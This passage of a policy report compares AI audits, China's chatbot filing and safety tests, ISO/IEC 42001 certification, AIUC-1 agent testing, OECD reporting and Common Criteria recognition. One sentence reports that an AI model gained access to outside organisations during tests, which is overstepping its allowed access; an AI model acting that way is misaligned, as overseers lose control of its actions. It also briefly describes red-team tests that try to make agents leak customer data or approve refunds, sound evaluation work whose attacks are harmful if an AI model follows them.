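|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model; some interviews and written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled testing; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
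| 2, moderate | Months; logs, decision records and past incidents; staff across the company; the model without safeguards | Careless safety work; selective use of test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that also defeats the monitoring; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
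| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade inspection | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates from January 2026, when only the first level was in use. The paper predicted that the second would become feasible by mid-2026 and the others perhaps during 2027, if investment began soon. It recommends the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

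Auditors under the accord are supposed to check whether controls work, which a first-level audit does poorly. If a company's policy forbids any release without the safety team's approval, a first-level auditor would read the policy and ask a manager whether people follow it, while a second-level auditor would examine the records of past releases and interview the staff who made the decisions. Either audit could satisfy the accord, and the first might cost half as much, so Sullivan's fear that cheap auditors will undercut careful ones looks reasonable. However, companies this large may care more about secrecy and speed than about saving $500,000.

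An audit's level also affects whether other countries would accept it. The second level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. An American customer might accept that assumption, but a rival government probably wouldn't. For purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, the paper suggests a fourth-level audit, which nobody can yet carry out. It says the auditors might have to come from several countries.

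Even a careful audit goes out of date, because a company can change the model or the software around it a week after the auditor leaves. The paper therefore proposes that findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, which would be stricter than Illinois's yearly report. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko writes that frontier systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

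### Using an American audit in Europe

A developer that has to hire an auditor under the White House accord will want to show the same report to the European Commission. The auditor's nationality should not matter, since the EU's code of practice does not restrict it. Being on California's registry might help show that an auditor is qualified, but the AI Office would not have to accept that as proof.

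The report would be most useful for the part of the code on responsibility inside the company. The code suggests a board committee and an internal audit function, which are close to what the accord describes. An auditor who confirmed that both existed and worked would give the AI Office relevant evidence.

It would be much weaker evidence about the model itself. An auditor could confirm that every filter works without asking whether the model could help someone make a weapon once the filters fail. The code's outside evaluators are supposed to investigate exactly that. To use one engagement for both purposes, a developer would have to add several things to the auditor's contract:

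- The auditor tests the particular model going on sale in Europe, including a version with as few safeguards as possible.
- The tests cover all four of the code's risks. The accord does not mention nuclear weapons or the manipulation of large populations.
- The auditor meets the code's conditions on expertise and independence.
- The results are ready in time for the developer's model report to the AI Office.

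The first change is the largest because it turns a review of a company into a test of a product, and a new flagship model would usually need another test. The others are mostly changes in wording.

As a non-signatory, Meta could still offer its auditor's report as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but the AI Office could find the report insufficient.

Because the accord is loose, a contract that met the European conditions and also covered internal controls would satisfy it. A developer that wanted only one auditor would therefore have a reason to follow the European specification, and its American customers would benefit from the stricter tests. But a developer could just as well hire one firm for a quick review in the US and another for Europe. Neither the accord nor the code requires developers to publish their auditors' contracts, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which option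 a developer has chosen.

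## China's filing and labelling rules for AI services

In China, a company has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it offers the public a chatbot. The main rules, the Interim Measures on generative AI, have applied since August 2023. An American developer may be able to use one audit in both the United States and the European Union, but that audit would be of little use in China.

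The duty to file covers generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A public chatbot would qualify, but the Toronto company's hiring tool probably wouldn't, because it ranks people for employers and publishes nothing. The EU's AI Act does treat the tool as high-risk.

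### From application to release

A Hangzhou company that trains a model and builds a chatbot on it must file the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The service filing includes a safety assessment, which the company can do itself or give to an outside evaluator. Officials review the filing and can put their own questions to the model.

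A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with a local office. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding applicants individually (gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

Once the chatbot is live, the company must display the model's name and its filing number. If the service falls under China's rules on "deep synthesis" (technology that generates or alters text, images or sound), the company must also verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*).

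Rules in force since September 2025 require two labels on AI-generated content. One is visible or audible, such as a line of text on a picture. The other is in the file's metadata and records that AI made the content and which company supplied it. Platforms check uploads for the metadata label and warn users when they find it. A mandatory national standard prescribes the format, so a foreign company that labels its output differently has to add the Chinese version. It can do this for Chinese users alone, without changing the model.

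The CAC enforces these duties. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026. The targets included unfiled services and missing labels. Huawei has started checking for both in its app store, so a developer without a filing number may be unable to reach customers there.

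Filing does not protect a company from liability. Under rules on human-like chatbots that took effect in July 2026, a provider cannot reduce its responsibility for harm by arguing that the chatbot acted autonomously.

### What the test measures

The safety assessment follows *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction says it supports filing, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

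The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company then has to prepare and pass several checks.

| Check | Minimum size | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
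| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Questions that test the model's output | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refusal |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | An answer |

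The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week. It updates the questions every month.

The EU's AI Act lacks figures like these, but they are less precise than they look. Each company assembles its own questions, so two companies' scores are not directly comparable, and a 90% score on easy questions may be weaker evidence of safety than an 80% score on hard ones. The pass mark is also an average, so a model could do badly on one risk and make up for it on the others.

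In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models. Some of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to write the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. All of the drafting organisations listed are Chinese, so foreign suppliers had even less of a voice than in Europe's standards committees.

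### Safety and politics in the same score

Regulators in the EU or California would find much of the standard familiar. It requires companies to get consent before training on personal information, look for backdoors in the model, fix security flaws, and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training within four clicks. A competent foreign laboratory could check most of these requirements.

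The first group of risks is more difficult. Some of its eight headings, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, cover material many governments restrict. Others are political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national interest or image, and undermining national unity. The last heading covers anything else Chinese law prohibits.

A developer cannot comply by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The list of questions that a general chatbot should not refuse must include at least 20 each on China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model has to answer these without including any of the 31 risks.

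Oddly, the pass mark alone might not exclude a model that failed every political question. The company must include at least 50 questions on each of the three clearly political headings, or 150 in a set of 2,000. If officials sampled all the subjects in proportion and the model answered everything else perfectly, it would score

$$1 - \frac{150}{2{,}000} = 92.5\%,$$

which is above 90%. The model would still fail the questions it is supposed to refuse, and I doubt that a provincial official would approve it on the strength of its average.

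China could in principle accept results from a foreign laboratory that tested against Chinese rules, as countries do under mutual recognition agreements. The laboratory's staff would have to decide whether an answer about Taiwan undermined national unity, and the CAC would have to trust them to decide as its own officials would. A laboratory in California might lose customers at home for doing this work. China is even less likely to accept American or European rules as equivalent, since they contain nothing that corresponds to the political headings in its own rules.

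Chinese results would not help much in Europe either. Biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control are central to the EU's code of practice, but none of the 31 risks in the Chinese test explicitly covers them. "Endangering national security" could be stretched to include some of them, but a model could still pass without being tested for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

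Trade law offers little help against the political rules themselves. The United States won a WTO case against China in 2009 over imports of books and films because China let only companies chosen by the state import them, when a less restrictive arrangement was available. The United States did not dispute that China could review their content to protect public morals.

Some of China's political limits reach users abroad through the models themselves. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 for anyone to download, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when people ran it outside China. This resembles the Brussels effect, because training a second model for foreigners would have cost DeepSeek money. But within a month the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer such questions, which gave customers who objected an alternative.

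### Apple, Samsung and the absent Americans

The register has grown quickly. Companies completed 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026. The CAC added 72 more filings for March and April, for a total of 868, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Another 530 apps had registered locally by then.

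On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including two from foreign companies, Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. It is less clear whether either counts as a foreign model. 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Reuters as saying that Apple trained a model for China with support from Alibaba. Alibaba has said that its Qwen models will handle tasks such as understanding images and generating content. 植德律师事务所 reports that the Beijing company ModelBest agreed to supply models for several of Samsung's flagship phones on the day of Samsung's filing.

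Apple filed through a subsidiary in Shanghai, which added tablets and laptops in November. Apple planned to release the phone version in December 2026 but had set no date for the other devices (EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026)). In mid-October, Chinese customers were still waiting, nearly two years after the service launched elsewhere (Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026)). European customers had waited about six months. Filing takes two months on average in Beijing, so it probably explains only part of the delay. Apple also needed a Chinese partner and had to build a different product. For models that run on a device, the national standard requires a filter on the device, with regular keyword updates and a log of safety events.

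None of the main American chatbots appears to have filed, partly because of the test. China also limits foreign ownership of many online services and restricts transfers of personal data abroad. The Interim Measures let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict Chinese access to their services themselves. OpenAI does not support users in China and began blocking access to its API from there in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese groups, wherever they operate, citing national security. Even if China accepted American test results, neither company would sell there under these policies.

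A 2024 version of the Chinese test required companies to build only on models that had already been filed, which ruled out most foreign ones. The 2025 standard omits this rule, so a Chinese company might be able to adapt a foreign model that is free to download, although officials may still prefer a domestic one.

### Chinese certificates and foreign ones

Filing differs from certification because the company can assess itself and a government office, rather than an independent body, accepts the result. China has a compulsory certification mark, called CCC, for goods such as cars and household appliances, but it does not appear to have one for AI models.

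China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024, so a company can voluntarily have its management of AI certified at home. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also offers voluntary product evaluations under the name "Trustworthy AI". A good result may impress customers, but it doesn't replace filing.

Chinese developers seek approvals and certificates recognised abroad when a law requires them or a customer asks for them. Infervision, a Beijing company whose software looks for disease in lung scans, has obtained both US clearance and the CE mark. Alibaba Cloud advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to its business customers, though there is no reliable count of how many others have one. Chinese chatbot makers have less reason to get certified, since neither the EU nor the United States requires it. China remains outside the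 Common Criteria arrangement, under which governments accept one another's security certificates for IT products.

### An organisation in Shanghai and an index

Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Indonesia has also signed one of Washington's reciprocal trade agreements, so it evidently sees no need to choose between China and the United States.

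The organisation is supposed to promote international cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), a China Daily report. The aims announced at the signing do not include setting common standards or accepting other members' test results. The members could add these later, but they would first have to decide what to do about China's political questions. Countries that mostly import AI might find one shared test cheaper than 29 national ones.

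Another Chinese-led project tries to measure how ready countries are for such cooperation. In November 2026 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, from S (the best) to D. One indicator combines mutual recognition of certificates with settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) scored S or A on it.

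| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Everything required for A, plus both a complaints channel and market-access rules, a cooperation agreement on AI with another country, and a national accreditation body that belongs to an international recognition arrangement |
| A | Recent cross-border cooperation on AI investigations or enforcement, a recent ruling on a foreign AI provider, and either a channel for cross-border complaints or market-access rules for foreign AI services |
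| B | Either the cooperation on enforcement or the ruling |
| C | Either the complaints channel or the market-access rules |
| D | None of the things required for C |

The indicator is a better guide to whether a government can act against foreign AI companies than to whether it trusts their certificates. Recognition matters only for the top grade, which requires the accreditation body to belong to a general network but does not require the country to accept any foreign AI certificates. A country that had only joined the network and signed a cooperation agreement would get a D, while one that had only fined a foreign chatbot company would get a B. Market-access rules count in a country's favour whether they admit foreign services or keep them out, so a filing requirement like China's could presumably raise its grade.

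Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries begin by exchanging methods and testing models together, and only gradually explore accepting one another's results. Tests of whether a model can hack or help with biological weapons would be the sensible place to start, because Chinese and British laboratories could compare those results without agreeing on politically sensitive topics such as Tiananmen Square.

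## ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD reporting framework

China, the United States and the EU disagree about what a chatbot may say, but companies in all three hold certificates to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard avoids this disagreement because it covers how a company manages AI and lets the company decide most of what its AI should and should not do.

### What the auditor checks

ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It has the same structure as their older standards for quality and information security. A company works out whom its AI affects and which rules apply (clause 4), makes senior managers responsible (5), assesses the risks and plans how to treat them (6), and provides the necessary staff and training (7). It then carries out the plan (8), checks the results (9) and corrects what went wrong (10).

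An annex to the standard lists controls that, according to *LAAF* (2026), cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, transparency and supplier relations. The company picks the ones it needs and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. Google Cloud's sales page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

The auditor normally reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its written policies. If the policy requires an impact assessment before each release, the auditor might ask for the assessments from three recent releases. The company must correct any serious failures before it gets a certificate, which typically lasts three years with a shorter surveillance audit every year (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026)). AWS, Amazon's cloud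 business, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

The certificate held by Auditdata, a Danish software company, shows how narrow certification can be. It covers the company's use of AI in developing and operating software, in consulting and in its own internal work. The certifier made its decision on 9 April 2026, a week after the last on-site audit, and must return within a year. The certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services" (Auditdata, 2026), so the company cannot use it to label its software the way it could use a CE mark.

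ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, came out in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), after AWS and Anthropic had received their certificates. Their auditors had to meet the general requirements for certifiers, which were not written with AI in mind.

### One accreditation, many countries

Anthropic got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman (Anthropic, 2025), which the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited. A bank in Tokyo that wants to buy access to Claude has probably never heard of Schellman or ANAB, so it needs some reason to trust them.

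Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI) tries to provide one. It replaced two older networks, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories. Accreditation bodies in the network evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Japan's accreditation body therefore accepts that ANAB checked Schellman properly, and the bank can look up the certificate in a public database. IAF had 99 member accreditation bodies, so the arrangement reaches far more countries than any treaty on AI.

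It binds only the accreditation bodies. The bank can still insist on its own audit, and no regulator has to accept the certificate as proof that a product is legal. Global ACI is trying to make the system easier to use. It plans to launch a common recognition mark on 1 May 2027, and in November it signed an agreement with the IEC intended to reduce duplicate assessments (Global ACI, 2026).

One accreditation may not be enough in practice. In March 2026 the certifier BSI announced that it was the first body to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three countries: the United States, Britain and the Netherlands (BSI, 2026). If every customer accepted any one of these accreditations, BSI would need only one. BSI may have sought the others simply for advertising, but customers may also prefer an accreditation body they know.

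### Who holds one

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to establish. The ISO Survey first counted them in its 2025 edition, which covers accredited certificates valid at the end of that year. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards in the survey. Of these, 2.95 million are for the three largest standards, which cover quality, the environment and workplace safety. The remaining 330,000 or so include certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and for well-established standards such as the one for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 probably accounts for a small fraction of them, since accredited certification began only in 2024.

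Several frontier developers hold the certification. CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Meta and xAI are not on the list, which may be incomplete. The scopes in the table come from the companies' own pages, such as OpenAI's *Security & privacy* and similar pages by Microsoft and Anthropic.

| Company | What it says its certification covers |
|---|---|
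| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; listed for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, with a further certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

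OpenAI's and Google's certificates differ in scope. OpenAI includes its models and describes itself as both a producer and a provider of AI. Google lists products, and the list doesn't make clear whether the auditor looked at how Google trains the Gemini models. A buyer concerned about training should therefore ask for the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

### What a certified company could still release

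Suppose the hiring company in Toronto has a certificate that covers how it develops its ranking tool. Its policy requires staff to compare the results for men and women before each release, and a director has to approve any gap above ten percentage points. A new version recommends 30% of qualified men for interview but 21% of equally qualified women. The gap is nine points, so staff record it and release the tool.

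Out of 1,000 qualified women, 90 fewer would get an interview than out of 1,000 qualified men. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, and a long-standing American rule of thumb for hiring tests treats anything below 80% as a warning of discrimination. An auditor could still find that the company had assessed the risk, set a limit of ten percentage points and kept to it. A good auditor might ask why the company chose that limit, but the standard doesn't specify an acceptable gap.

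*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says, in general terms, that the certificate attests to a process for finding and treating risks, not to the safety, legality or fairness of any particular system. EY CertifyPoint also warns on Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the quality standard, that it does not vouch for how well the company performs and gives no immunity from legal obligations. An injured applicant could therefore still sue, and the certificate would be at most evidence that the company had taken some care.

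In summer 2026, for example, Anthropic had been certified for a year and a half when one of its models gained access to outside organisations during tests. Sampling a company's procedures once a year is not a good way to find out what a model will do when a test environment is badly configured, so the incidents do not mean that the auditor was careless.

The EU's AI Act requires more than a management process, because its requirements apply to each high-risk system. Autischer and colleagues note that a management standard is not a technical specification for such systems. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to contracts or law. It is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

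CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, to satisfy customers around the world, and EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, to comply with European law. Large companies can afford both, but small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

### What happened with the older standards

Nobody has yet shown that ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer, and there has been little time to try. ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001 have a similar design and have been studied for decades.

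ISO management standards have spread widely. At the end of 2025 there were 1.61 million valid certificates for ISO 9001 and 739,390 for ISO 14001. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006) used data on 108 countries over seven years and found that firms adopted ISO 14001 more often when it was already common in their country's main export markets. Exporting mostly to countries with few certificates had no such effect.

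This is probably the best evidence that buyers alone can spread a voluntary certificate across borders. A parts maker in Brazil with German customers has a reason to get certified even if the Brazilian government doesn't care, and an Indian software firm that sells to American banks could have the same reason to get an AI certificate. But the study used country-level figures, so it cannot show that particular exporters responded to particular customers, and it counted certificates rather than measuring pollution.

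*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did. Cleaner facilities may be more likely to volunteer, but the result held when the study controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record and modelled the decision to join.

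A standard that sets no emission limits can apparently still reduce emissions. I am cautious about expecting the same effect in AI. These plants were already subject to a strict federal law, enforced with inspections and fines, and the certificate may have worked partly by helping managers avoid violations. American plants also have to report many of their emissions to the government, which gives managers and researchers figures to track. There is no comparable register of biased rankings or near-misses with AI agents.

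The evidence on ISO 9001 is more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to get certified. Even if certification caused these differences, it seems to have helped the businesses more than it improved worker safety.

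An average can also hide companies that got the certificate and changed little. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) measured how thoroughly certified facilities in the United States had put ISO 14001 into daily practice, and compared that with each facility's environmental performance. The quality of implementation varied a good deal, and facilities that implemented the standard well performed better than those that did not.

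A buyer sees the same certificate either way. The auditor is supposed to notice the difference, but the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

### Testing agents every quarter

Some business customers want to know how an AI product behaves. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also works on AI insurance, published a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. An auditor reviews the safeguards of the company seeking certification, and testers attack the agent, for example by trying to make a customer-service agent reveal another customer's address or approve a refund it should refuse. The certificate lasts a year, and the testing is repeated at least every quarter.

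AIUC designed the standard to accompany a SOC 2 report, which many American companies already demand from software suppliers. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a supplier's controls for security and, if the supplier chooses, other areas such as privacy. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Type 2 reports, which cover how the controls worked over several months. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists for business buyers which products fall under SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. This may be because the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers every product, or because buyers ask about security more often.

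A SOC 2 report can confirm that a company encrypts customer records and disables former employees' passwords, but it would not normally show whether someone could get those records from the company's AI agent just by asking. AIUC-1 is meant to fill that gap. Its quarterly tests also suit software better than ISO's annual audits, because a company that updates its agent weekly releases about 13 versions between quarterly tests and 52 between annual audits.

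More frequent testing is useful only if the tests are good. Current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world because scores are inflated or test conditions are unrealistic (Tiedrich, 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*). AIUC-1 also lacks the international backing of ISO/IEC 42001. One private company controls it, and foreign buyers have to decide whether to trust that company. AIUC-1 could still spread as SOC 2 did if enough large American customers required it in their contracts. Foreign suppliers would then have to pay for certification even though no government had imposed a barrier.

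If AIUC or its partners insure the agents it certifies, they lose money when one causes an expensive accident. An ISO certifier has no such direct stake in the product. There is no good evidence yet on whether a financial stake makes the tests stricter or the agents safer.

### Reports to the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a reporting scheme that doesn't issue certificates. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 companies have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The original questions covered, among other things, how a company identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, governs itself and labels AI-generated content.

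Twenty organisations took part in the first round of the OECD reporting framework, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They make up a decent share of the leading American developers but a tiny number of companies overall. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, a shorter form that it hopes smaller companies will use. It is open to companies that develop, build on or use advanced AI.

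Nobody audits the answers, so a company that says it tests its models for biological risks does not have to prove it to the OECD. Because the answers are published, customers, journalists and the company's own staff can compare them with what they know, which they cannot do with the confidential reports that go to the EU's AI Office. Companies may also use one voluntary scheme to support another. Anthropic, for example, cites its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under its commitments to the Hiroshima code.

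The reporting framework overlaps with European law, though less than it first appears. In *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter (2026) describe a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA. It found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that the AI Act or the code of practice also covers, and that 58% of those questions have strong or partial alignment with the European text. As a share of all the questions, that is

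$$0.80 \times 0.58 \approx 46\%.$$

A little under half of the questions match EU duties even partly. Ségerie and Salter still see this as good news for companies that already comply in Europe, since they can reuse their evidence for the OECD. I agree, but the reuse works mostly in one direction. A signatory of the EU code can turn its framework and test results into a few paragraphs for the OECD. A company that has written only those paragraphs would still have to do the tests, find outside evaluators and write a model report for the AI Office.

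### The Paris Declaration

In November 2026 some governments tried to add outside testing to these voluntary commitments. The leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November with nine companies (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

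In one passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. The developers' own promises are much weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let an outsider test a model without safeguards could argue that not allowing such tests is its existing practice.

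The declaration sets no deadline and does not define a qualified evaluator. The White House accord is also voluntary, but it sets a date by which companies must hire an auditor. The declaration's provision for outside testing adds very little for Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, which had already promised more in the EU's code. That code requires outside evaluators for the most capable models unless an exemption applies.

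Its plans for sharing results could be more useful. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing tools and protocols. They also want an existing international network on AI measurement to make results easier to compare between countries. If laboratories in Tokyo and London ran the same test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks and got matching scores, each government would have some reason to accept the other's result, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot give them, however many countries accept it.

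## Mutual recognition in IT security and medical devices

Since 1998, governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) have accepted each other's security certificates for IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating these products. Governments have made similar agreements for medical devices and medicines, but some of those agreements failed. These older industries offer better evidence than AI does about when one government will rely on another's tests.

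### How a firewall gets certified

An American company that wants to sell a firewall to government agencies starts by choosing one of nine accredited commercial laboratories, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025). The company and the laboratory pick a protection profile, a baseline list of security requirements for one type of product. They then write a security target, which applies those requirements to the firewall.

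The laboratory checks the security features against the profile, searches public records for known weaknesses and tests for them. It sends its report to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs. If NIAP finds the report accurate and complete, it certifies the firewall and adds it to a national and an international list. Agencies in other member countries can then buy the firewall without evaluating it again.

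The company and the laboratory also choose which features to test. If the firewall includes remote access to the office, they can leave that feature out, and NIAP's list did not clearly show buyers such omissions.

Certificates often state an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. The level describes how rigorously evaluators examined the product, so an EAL4 product is not necessarily safer than an EAL2 one. Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) reports that 85 of 1,472 certified products (about 6%) had reached EAL6 or above in 2020.

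The arrangement has 36 members, listed in Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA*. Half of them, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, issue certificates, while the rest only accept them. China and Russia are not members.

Members also examine each other's certifiers. A separate European agreement, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), describes checks much like those in the CCRA. Before a new certifier joins, existing members watch it handle a real evaluation, a step they call shadow certification, and must all agree to admit it. At least two experienced members then reassess it, ideally at least every five years. If a dispute persists, a member can refuse the certificates concerned.

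### Why recognition shrank

Under the CCRA's earlier rules, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. But some certifiers were stricter than others, and companies could choose which one to use. Anderson describes German evaluations as extremely hard to pass and Spanish ones as easy, and says that nobody inside the system could admit this publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. He was a fierce critic of the scheme and gives no data for his ranking, but some members behaved as if they shared his doubts.

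In early 2010 the US scheme announced that it would evaluate only products that followed an American-written profile. Where none existed, it would consider a product only at EAL2. Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010) called this a step back from mutual recognition. The testing company atsec complained in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some countries had apparently stopped trusting others' certificates at levels they used to accept.

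The members responded with the collaborative protection profile, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together, along with a specific method for testing against it. They hoped for "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", according to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*, agreed in Paris in September 2012. Two countries objected to limiting recognition of all other certificates to EAL2, but the revised arrangement of September 2014 included that limit. The table compares the revised arrangement with the European agreement, using the limits in *International Agreements*, a page by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI.

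| Product | Highest level recognised under the CCRA | Highest level recognised under the European agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated against a collaborative profile | The profile's level: normally EAL2, at most EAL4 | EAL4 |
| Evaluated without one | EAL2 | EAL4 |
| Smart cards, and hardware devices with security boxes | The same limits as for other products | Up to EAL7, if the certifier has qualified for that type of product |

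A smart card that Germany certified at EAL6 without a collaborative profile could therefore count as EAL6 in France. In Japan it would count as EAL2, under a rule in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. A Japanese bank could still give weight to the German report, but the arrangement would not oblige Japan to recognise the higher level.

A collaborative profile can go as high as EAL4 only if its drafters show that the evaluation work is objective enough for every member's scheme to carry out. This is demanding because the least experienced certifier must be able to reach the same result as the most experienced.

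Anderson thought that outside Europe, manufacturers had gained control of the new profiles. He pointed to certified fax machines that did not encrypt faxes and merely worked as a buyer would expect. If he was right, the reform may have made results comparable partly by testing products against easier requirements.

He also explains that a bank that used a certified device can argue that it followed industry practice and was not negligent, which makes it harder for a defrauded customer to recover the money. The Common Criteria themselves leave the question of liability to others.

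### Source code and suspicion

EAL4 is the first level at which evaluators have to examine source code. A company may not want a foreign laboratory to see its code, and a government may worry about what the laboratory finds. Several certifiers, including those of the United States and Spain, belong to intelligence agencies, which could use an unpublished flaw in a foreign firewall for spying.

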